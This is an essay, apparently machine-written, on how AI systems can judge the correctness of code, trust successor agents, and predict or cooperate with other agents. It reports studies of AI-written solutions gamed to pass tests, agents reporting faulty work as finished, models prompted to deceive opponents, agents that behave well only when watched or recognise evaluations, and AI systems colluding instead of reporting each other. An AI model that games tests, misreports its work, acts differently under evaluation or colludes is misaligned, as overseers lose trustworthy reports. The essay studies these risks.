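A fair test of forecasts on open problems would have models state credences before anyone knows the answers, and would cover a whole list of problems, not only those that are later solved. Researchers should also ask about each conjecture and its negation in separate conversations, because the two credences should add up to 1. If a model gives 0.8 to both, it is responding to the wording, and we can detect this before anyone settles the conjecture.

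## How an AI should judge code it wrote or runs on

An AI system that writes software has more ways to check its beliefs than one that judges conjectures, because it can run the code. For example, it might write a function that should return the absolute value of a 32-bit whole number, which can be anything from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The code returns *x* if *x* is zero or more and −*x* if it is negative. To support the claim "this function never returns a wrong answer", the system can test the function, argue from the structure of its code, or write a formal proof.

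### Passed tests

Suppose a function fails on a fraction *p* of its inputs, and we test it on *n* random ones. It passes every test with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 3/*n*, this is about *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or 5%. If the function passes all 10,000 of 10,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000, since a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. As with random primality tests, the probability that the rate is that low also depends on our credence beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

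If the function's error rate is at most 3 in 10,000, a program that calls it a million times a day could still get 300 wrong answers a day. To bring the bound down to one in a billion, we would need three billion passing tests.

An absolute-value function can be wrong and still almost certainly pass 10,000 random tests. In Java, for example, the function for signed 32-bit integers returns a negative number when given −2,147,483,648. The correct answer, 2,147,483,648, is one more than the largest such integer, so the result wraps round to −2,147,483,648. Only one of the 4.3 billion possible inputs triggers the fault, and 10,000 random tests have about one chance in 430,000 of including it.

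The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the tests use numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, they give no bound for numbers outside that range. An attacker who knows an input that makes the code fail can send it every time.

AI-written code often fails on kinds of input that nobody tested. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system changes the project's code, and its solution counts as correct if it passes tests the system hasn't seen. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a task that involved giving a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 solutions passed even though they didn't convert the password to text. When the researchers strengthened the benchmark's tests, they rejected about 20% of the solutions from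 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). Of 100 rejected solutions that they read, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 solutions, written by newer models, that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. An AI auditor searched each solution for a violated requirement and had to demonstrate the violation with a test that the reference solution passed and the audited solution failed. A second AI system threw out tests that demanded anything the task hadn't asked for. The auditors found violations in 34.4% of the solutions, which lowered the share of all attempts that counted as successful from 50.6% to 33.2%. The violation rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified but 43.5% on DeepSWE, even though DeepSWE's tests were written from scratch to avoid letting such violations through.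 If the auditors were right, someone who knew only that a solution had passed should have been at most about 92% confident that it was correct on SWE-bench Verified, and 56% on DeepSWE.

Tests can also be too strict. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two AI judges to look for tests that enforce details the task never mentions. The judges flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in the harder SWE-bench Pro. When Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the tests on flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 solutions that had failed now passed. Yu and colleagues had found the same problem in their own added tests for 53 tasks, and corrected those tests before counting.

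Sometimes people can't tell whether a solution is right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people inspected 77 solutions that behaved differently from the reference. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

### Code fitted to its tests

In one DeepSWE task, a program had to produce compressed data that was smaller than an earlier version. One model's solution cut off the end of the data whenever it was too long. The result was no longer valid compressed data, but the test checked only its length.

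Less blatant fitting happens whenever a system edits its code until the tests pass. If someone adjusts a formula until it matches five known values, the match gives little reason to expect the sixth to fit. Tests that guided the revision are likewise much less likely to expose a remaining fault. For checked cases of a conjecture, *h* measured the corresponding chance.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) measured this with tests that an AI system had written for 449 tasks. Of the solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 passed these tests, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues report that after the model revised its code in response to the AI-written tests, 251 solutions passed them, but 64 of those failed the benchmark's. Revision therefore added 22 passes overall, 14 of them wrong. It was still worth doing because it produced eight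 more correct solutions, but a pass obtained this way was much weaker evidence that the code was correct.

A system can avoid part of this problem by setting some tests aside and running them only after the code is finished. Someone else should preferably write these tests, because a model that has misunderstood the task may repeat the misunderstanding in both the code and the tests.

### Arguments from the structure of the code

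A careful reader can find the fault in the absolute-value function without running it. If *x* is zero or more, the function returns it unchanged, which is right. Otherwise it negates *x*, which can go wrong only if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. The negative numbers go one further than the positive ones, so there is exactly one bad input. If we change the function to return a 64-bit number, the result always fits, and nothing else in the code could produce a wrong answer.

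We can apply Gowers's method for conjectures to software by listing what would have to be true for the code to fail, such as a number growing too large, a list being empty or two processes changing the same data at once. We then check whether anything in the code could cause these conditions, and test for the ones we can't rule out. For this function, testing the four inputs −2,147,483,648, −1, 0 and 2,147,483,647 is more useful than testing 10,000 random ones.

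Yu and colleagues' experiments support this. Their first set of added tests exposed at least one wrong solution in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests to run more of the relevant lines raised the number of tasks only to 198. They then had a model invent plausible but wrong solutions and wrote tests to catch those, which raised it to 251.

A structural argument fails if its list of possible causes leaves one out. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the remaining range. In *Programming Pearls* (1986), Jon Bentley argued that a version of it was correct. But the usual code finds the middle by adding two positions and halving the sum, and with more than about a billion entries the sum can be too large for a signed 32-bit integer. Joshua Bloch put the same mistake in Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years. The argument was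 sound for whole numbers of any size but left out the 32-bit limit, and hardly anyone had lists long enough to trigger the error.

### How well AI systems judge code by reading it

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models how likely it was that finished solutions to 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks were correct. Each model judged solutions that a copy of itself had written.

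| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures when they had seen only the task than when they had also seen the solution, though the difference may have been chance. Seeing a plausible solution seems to have made them more confident. Models can also be overconfident before they start work. Every model in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) overestimated its success on 1,140 Python tasks. The same happens with conjectures. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave itself an average 61.7% chance of settling each of 87 open problems and settled nine.

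Kaddour and colleagues then told the models to look for bugs before answering. One model had given a one-line change that requested an extra piece of data an 85% chance of being correct. When told to look for bugs, it noticed that a later step would drop that data and lowered its estimate to 25%. The change was wrong. The instruction reduced overconfidence in all three models, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad solutions alike. The other two lowered theirs more for bad solutions, but with only 100 tasks, that difference could also be due to chance.

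Newer models are much better programmers, but they still seem to be poor reviewers. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same requests. The models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong solutions, and no model accepted right solutions at a rate more than 15 percentage points above its rate for wrong ones. Approval by one of these seven therefore multiplies the odds that the code is right by at most about 1.2, which would raise a credence of 0.5 to only 0.54. The test was hard, since every wrong solution contained a mistake that its author had missed, but reviewers are there to catch such mistakes.

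An AI system that has just written some code should base its initial confidence in it on how often its code for similar tasks has been correct. It should move far from that figure only for a specific reason, such as having found or ruled out a particular way the code could fail.

### What a formal proof adds

A proof covers every input, including those no tester thought of. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI system rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved, as no set of tests could, that compressing any data up to a size limit and then decompressing it gives back the original.

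AI systems have become much better at producing such proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models wrote programs and proved that the programs met given specifications. The models succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 44.2% in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 26.8% in Lean. By October 2026, the system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) could solve nearly all of the established benchmarks, but it proved only 1,054 of 2,000 newly generated statements.

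Larger programs are harder to verify. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 projects, each with several interdependent modules. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. The missing proofs matter because the code may violate a specification that hasn't been proved.

A proof guarantees only what its specification states. Lean's ordinary whole numbers have no upper limit, so Lean would accept a proof that our absolute-value function is always right, even though the 32-bit program fails on one input. Because of that input, we could not prove the same theorem for 32-bit numbers. The zlib theorem alone doesn't show that the library compresses anything, since a program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy it.

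Wrong specifications are common. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 specifications in CLEVER, a benchmark for verified code in Lean. Where the specification was sound, AI systems succeeded up to 96.2% of the time, so on small problems like these the specification is now a bigger worry than the proof.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a mistake in AI-written code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The code packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. It passed every proof check, and the smallest version also passed its tests. Only tests with known answers for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

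A specification may also leave out something important, such as speed. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that produced verified programs for 52 of 100 competition problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers translated these programs into Python and ran them on the competition's tests, 6 passed, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. None failed for a wrong answer. The translation may have slowed the programs down, but a proof that a program's answers are correct sets no limit on the program's running time.

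A specification can be checked in several ways. The system in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) tests the specification on random examples before writing any proof, to see whether it permits wrong outputs. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, which revealed errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs catch contradictory specifications, but not consistent ones that demand the wrong thing. An AI system that writes both the specification and the code can weaken the specification until the proof goes through. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) therefore recommends that organisations review changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code.

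### The software and hardware underneath

Code that has been proved to meet its specification still depends on the proof checker, the compiler and the machine. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a bogus proof of the theorem look as if Lean had checked it. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. An important proof should therefore go through several independent checkers, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did.

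The verified zlib relied on unverified software. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), 105 million automated test runs found one fault in a part that the proof didn't cover and another in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the second fault as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

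Hardware faults can be as rare as the bad input to the absolute-value function. In 1994 Thomas Nicely was adding the reciprocals of twin primes when he found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one random division in nine billion.

An AI system judging the software it runs on must also check that the source code it reads matches the program that is running. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in a 1984 lecture how to alter a compiler so that it adds a back door to the login program. The altered compiler also adds the alteration to any new compiler it builds, so the source code of both the compiler and the login program looks clean. Even a perfect proof about that source code would not protect against the back door. The system would have to check the compiled program, or rebuild it with an unrelated compiler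 and compare the results.

Nobody has a full specification of what a general-purpose neural network should do. A proof can cover the code that runs the network, or a narrow property such as never sending data to certain addresses. For the rest, we rely on tests and whatever structural arguments people or estimators like ARC's can find.

### Why a system can't vouch for its own proofs

Suppose an agent accepts only claims it has proved in a formal system *T*. If *T* is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, two theorems show that the agent cannot also prove that every statement provable in *T* is true. Because we can encode proofs as numbers, *T* can express "*T* proves *P*" as a statement of arithmetic, written □*P*.

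Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that *T* can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is more general. In the notation of Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, it is

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.

In other words, if *T* proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then *T* already proves *P*. The proof uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself:

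1. By a method due to Gödel, we can construct a sentence *S* that *T* proves equivalent to "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*".
2. Suppose *T* proves *S*. Then *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*". It can also check its proof of *S*, so it proves "*T* proves *S*". From these two, it proves *P*. *T* can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □*S* → □*P*.
3. We are assuming that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Combined with step 2, this means that *T* proves □*S* → *P*.
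4. □*S* → *P* is equivalent to *S*, so *T* proves *S*.
5. *T* can check that proof, so it proves □*S*. By step 3, it then proves *P*.

If *T* could prove □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and be inconsistent. Gödel's theorem is the case where *P* is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "*T* never proves 0 = 1", which means that *T* is consistent.

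This causes trouble for an agent that wants to hand control to a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose the agent runs a power grid and changes a setting only after proving in *T* that the change is safe, and it has designed a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent can prove that if the successor makes a change, then *T* proves the change is safe. But to conclude that the change *is* safe, the agent needs □*P* → *P*, where *P* is "this change is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for changes it can already prove safe. If it could work through all of those proofs in advance, it wouldn't need a faster successor. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle. It applies equally to the agent's trust in its own future decisions.

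The obstacle doesn't show that the successor is unsafe or that the agent should doubt *T*. It also doesn't affect most software verification, because the agent can still prove particular facts about the successor's code, such as that the successor never changes a setting without first finding a proof.

### Approving a successor anyway

One reply is to use a stronger system. Let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T* with □*P* → *P* added as an axiom for every *P*. An agent that reasons in *T*<sub>1</sub> can approve a successor that reasons in *T*. But the successor is then weaker than the agent, and by the same argument it can approve only successors that are weaker still. An agent that starts three levels above *T* reaches *T* after three handovers. This reply works better for a human overseer or a separate checking program, which doesn't need the successor to be as strong as itself. The overseer still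 has to trust the stronger system for reasons other than proof, as mathematicians do with the axioms of set theory.

The agent could instead settle for a weaker guarantee by requiring the successor to submit a proof with each important action, and checking the proof before allowing the action. The agent then has a proof of *P* itself, so it doesn't need □*P* → *P*. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s as proof-carrying code, so that a computer could safely run programs from strangers. Checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one, so a slow agent can supervise a fast successor, but it can never stop supervising. A logical inductor's trust in its later credences is weaker in a different way, because it is only probabilistic and holds only in the long run.

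Trust can also come from a track record. If the successor makes 10,000 supervised decisions without a fault, the 3/*n* bound applies again, so we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on decisions of that kind is at most about 3 in 10,000. This method needs no proofs and works for neural networks, but it has all the weaknesses of testing. The record is weak evidence of how the successor will behave in rare emergencies or when it isn't supervised.

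Somebody other than the successor also has to decide what counts as a fault. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents sequences of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code the agent had already produced. On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the sequences, because they reported faulty work as finished and then built on it. Agents completed 59% of the sequences when they received a single outside message that the last step had failed and had one chance to repair it. An agent that graded its own work would have recorded many of those failures as successes.

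The agent can avoid the Löbian obstacle if its successor only needs to do the same things faster. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents improved 156 of 189 programs and proved that each new version gave the same output as the old one for every input. An agent with such a proof about its own replacement wouldn't need to show that either version reasons soundly, because the replacement would make the same decisions. It would also make the same mistakes, and the proof would not cover any new ability.

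## How an AI should predict other agents

An agent that hands over to a successor usually knows who designed the successor and why, but most other agents that an AI system meets will belong to someone else and have different goals. If such an agent is a program that the AI system can read, its choice in a given situation is a mathematical fact, like a distant digit of π. Unlike the digit, the choice may depend on what the AI system believes about it, because the other agent may be predicting the AI system and acting on that prediction. The other agent may also choose what evidence the AI system sees.

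Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give an example of how prediction can fail when it affects the choice being predicted. An agent can take 50 cents or open a box. The box contains a dollar if the agent's program, run on this decision, takes the 50 cents, and otherwise it is empty. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance. If it knew it would take the 50 cents, it would know that the box was full and would open it. If it knew it would open the box, it would know that the box was empty and would take the 50 cents. So no agent can be logically omniscient here and also choose the best option. Two agents that reason about each other can face the same problem.

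### Programs that read each other

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each instead of 2.

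In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing. Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of this one, and otherwise defect". Both programs then cooperate. If one player submitted anything else, the other's program would defect and that player would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium.

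This cooperation is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one program is enough to make both defect. Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He thought the winner had contained the right words and defected anyway. An AI system needs to predict what the other program does, and the program's text is useful only as a means to that.

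### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

Less obviously, two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each waits for a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that neither can go first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, and around 95% guessed that they would defect. Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* be "the second FairBot cooperates", and write □ for "it is provable that", as before.

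1. From the two programs' code, □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would give a proof of each, so □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
3. By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" is therefore provable.

Both searches can find this proof, so both programs cooperate. The theorem that lets each program prove the other will cooperate also prevents an agent from proving that its own proofs are reliable.

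Barasz and colleagues worked with unlimited proof searches. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of at most *k* characters, and two FairBots with this limit still cooperate if *k* is large enough. The programs can be written in different programming languages and needn't resemble each other, as long as each cooperates once it proves that the other will.

Whether an agent searches for a proof of cooperation or a proof of defection matters a great deal. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates by default. Two CupodBots still defect against each other when *k* is large, although their rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. The same argument produces a self-fulfilling proof of defection.

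Critch and colleagues left open what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* with a proof checked in Lean. In their proof system, "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable labels, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The swap turns each of the two programs into the other, so they must take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, which leaves CupodBot, the friendlier program, with a payoff of 0.

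FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for this second check. For example, FairBot defects against a program that always defects because it finds no proof that the program will cooperate, but proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that FairBot's own proof system is consistent.

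Proof has three main drawbacks. The first is that finding one can take a huge amount of computation. A program that tries every string from a 50-character alphabet in alphabetical order could need around 10<sup>1699</sup> attempts to find a 1,000-character proof. Critch and colleagues note that two FairBots would finish almost at once if they tried the right proof first. An agent that wants others to trust it could also attach the proof to its code.

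Second, a true prediction may have no short enough proof. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is literally CupodBot. It cooperates with FairBot because it finds no such proof. To predict this, FairBot must prove, within its own limit, that a search with the same limit fails. Whether FairBot can do this depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof a system needs to show that it has no short proof of a contradiction.

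Third, FairBot rewards only cooperation that it can verify. It treats a cooperative opponent whose code is too tangled to verify the same way it treats a defector. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

### Cooperation by simulation

An agent that can't prove what a program will do may still be able to run it. But if two agents each simulate the other in order to copy its choice, each simulation starts another and the process never ends. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without running a simulation. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's choice.

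Suppose two such programs meet and ε is 0.05. Each program has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain contains 20 programs on average. The last one cooperates and the others copy it, so both players are certain to cooperate.

An opponent can't gain by defecting more often against Oesterheld's program. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, the program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95*p*. With the payoffs above, the opponent's expected payoff is 1.1 + 0.9*p*, which is highest when it always cooperates. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

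The method requires running a copy of the opponent but not understanding how the copy works, so in principle it works on a neural network. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that it also works with FairBot. Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate if FairBot does, so a proof that the program will cooperate leads FairBot to cooperate, and the program then cooperates too.

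Greater safety requires more computation, though. With ε at 0.05, a program that always defects can exploit the other program 5% of the time. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces this to 1% but raises the average chain to 100 programs. Even at 0.05, about one chain in 170 has more than 100 programs, which could take a lot of computation if each is a large model that runs for an hour. If every program ran two simulations instead of one, each level would have on average 1.9 times as many programs as the one before, and the computation might never finish.

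Simulation has a more basic limit too. Tennenholtz showed, roughly, that programs can sustain any outcome in which both players do at least as well as they could guarantee on their own. According to Cooper and colleagues, programs that simulate each other can't reach all of these outcomes unless they have access to the same random numbers.

### Learning what to expect

The third method needs no source code. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's "boundedly rational inductive agents" make a series of decisions and learn from the rewards. In every round, each hypothesis on the agent's list recommends an option and predicts its reward, and the agent states how much reward it expects to get. In the long run, the agent's average reward must not fall below what it expects. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by choosing the options it recommends.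 The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall of rewards from predictions in those tests keeps growing.

An agent can do this by holding an auction in every round, much as a logical inductor uses simulated traders. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that overestimate their rewards run out of wealth, but a small allowance lets them try again occasionally.

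Such an agent learns to take the 50 cents instead of the box almost every time. The hypothesis "take the 50 cents and expect 50 cents" is always right, so the agent must eventually expect at least that much and earn it on average. It can't do that by opening the box, which never pays. The agent doesn't have to work out what it would have got by choosing differently.

When two of these agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, they can learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about the current round. The easiest case is exact copies with the same history, which always make the same choice, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. Agents that are not copies keep cooperating only if they tend to do badly when they test defection, for instance because both happen to defect in the same rounds. If they tested it at unrelated times, defecting against a cooperator would yield 3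 and cooperation would collapse.

The theory doesn't predict cooperation in general. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee alone, some pair of these agents will settle arbitrarily close to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pair could cooperate 99% of the time, or cooperate 1% of the time and defect together otherwise, for an average payoff of 1.01 each. So you can predict very little about what an agent will do from knowing that it learns rationally in this sense. As with logical induction, the guarantees hold only in the long run.

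### When the other agent chooses the evidence

Numerical evidence can mislead mathematicians. For example, li(*x*) overestimates the number of primes up to *x* over a very long range before it first underestimates it. An agent's record of good behaviour is harder to interpret, because being watched can make an agent behave well, whereas counting primes doesn't change them.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that another agent is treacherous, and that a treacherous agent would cheat in 10% of its dealings. If you observe 50 honest dealings, your credence that it is trustworthy should rise to 0.995, because a treacherous agent would have only about a 0.5% chance of such a record. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a treacherous agent can tell when you are watching, and cheats only when you aren't. The same record then justifies a credence of only 0.77, and more observations of this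 kind can't raise it above that. Unannounced checks on real dealings would help much more, if the agent can't recognise them.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a related result about games. Suppose each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. Then, if players don't choose programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. Black-box testing allows such swaps because a program can pass the tests and still behave differently on any other input. Duclaux and colleagues connect this problem to the concern that AI models may recognise evaluations and behave differently in them.

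The other agent may also choose which true facts to reveal. It could publish only the transcripts in which it behaved well, like the dishonest author who searches for 20 values for which a composite number passes a primality test. An adversary can also swing a naive Bayesian's credence in an undecided statement by choosing which theorems to show it first. So an AI system should consider how the evidence reached it, and give little weight to a favourable selection that a treacherous agent could also have produced.

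Analogy has a similar weakness. In mathematics, an analogy is only as strong as the hope that one explanation covers both cases. Two copies of the same model, given the same input, have an obvious common explanation for their behaviour. But a resemblance that anyone can fake is weak evidence, as the tournament with the passwords showed. A shared writing style or a stated commitment to fairness is easy to imitate, so an AI should give weight to a similarity mainly when that similarity helps produce the behaviour.

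Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much information programs need about each other to cooperate. They gave each of eight hand-written programs, including FairBot and CupodBot, only a signal about which of the eight it was facing. They defined transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent that the signal removes. Each program cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it were certain of that opponent's identity.

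When the required probability was 0.8 and the signal reflected how similarly programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 when the required probability was 0.5, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. Defection remained an equilibrium throughout. These exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, so we can infer little about language models from them.

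More cooperation between AI systems can be worse for people. If one system is supposed to report another's misconduct, cooperation between them is collusion, and the people who rely on the reports may want the two systems to know less about each other.

### Experiments with language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models predict a program's behaviour from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They also tested versions without comments or informative class names, and versions with every name scrambled, to stop models from relying on helpful names.

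| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The models understood much of the code, though they did worse on strategies that use random numbers. But the researchers found the right answers by running each strategy for ten rounds, so an agent that could run the code would have had little need to predict. The task was also easier than predicting a real opponent, because the strategies played against a fixed program and weren't trying to predict the model.

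In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Every pairing had ten runs of ten stages each. At each stage, both players submitted a Python program that could read the opponent's program, and the two programs then played a ten-round game. Before writing the next program, the model received the opponent's previous code and the results. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some players simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

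The deceptive players wrote programs that looked harmless or misleading more often than the others, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. All three types did best against the honest players, who lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. When the researchers used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread, the repeated prisoner's dilemma had two stable results, one all honest and one all deceptive. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers took over the population.

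The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and mostly turned into variants of tit for tat, which responds to past moves. Tit for tat also works between programs that can't read each other's code, so the experiment doesn't show that readable code made the players more cooperative. It suggests that learning from behaviour was easier for these models than writing programs that analyse other programs.

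Predicting another language model differs from predicting a short program. The closest evidence comes from Kaddour and colleagues' study of code review, in which models greatly overestimated how often copies of themselves had succeeded, so being the same model evidently didn't make the predictions accurate. The models tested are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better.

### Agents made of neural networks

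Today's leading AI systems fit the theory only partly. Someone who has a network's weights can read every number in it, but nobody knows how to use those numbers to prove that the network will keep a promise. Simulation is more practical when the weights are public, but the copy must be given everything the real agent will see, including its memory, instructions and search results. If the copy's input differs in a way it can detect, it may behave differently from the original. When a company keeps the weights secret, others can only send the model questions and observe its answers.

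Both proof and simulation also assume that the agent is showing its real program. Barasz and colleagues call their perfectly reliable exchange of source code notably artificial. An agent could publish FairBot's code and run something else, and a correct proof about the published code would not predict its behavior. Learning from rewards avoids this problem because it depends on what the agent actually did. But its guarantees concern long-run averages, which hardly change if the agent betrays once after 10,000 honest rounds, even if that round mattered most.

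Language models could help predict other agents by reading code that is too complicated for a proof search. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. Unlike FairBot, a model that does this can misjudge an opponent and cooperate with a defector.

AI systems could predict each other more reliably if each delegated a decision to a short program, as the players in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment did. Two purchasing agents, for example, could each give a trusted third party a program that controls a payment. Each could then prove what the other's program will do without understanding the network that wrote it. The third party would have to run exactly those programs and prevent the agents from overriding them, and the proof would cover only that payment.
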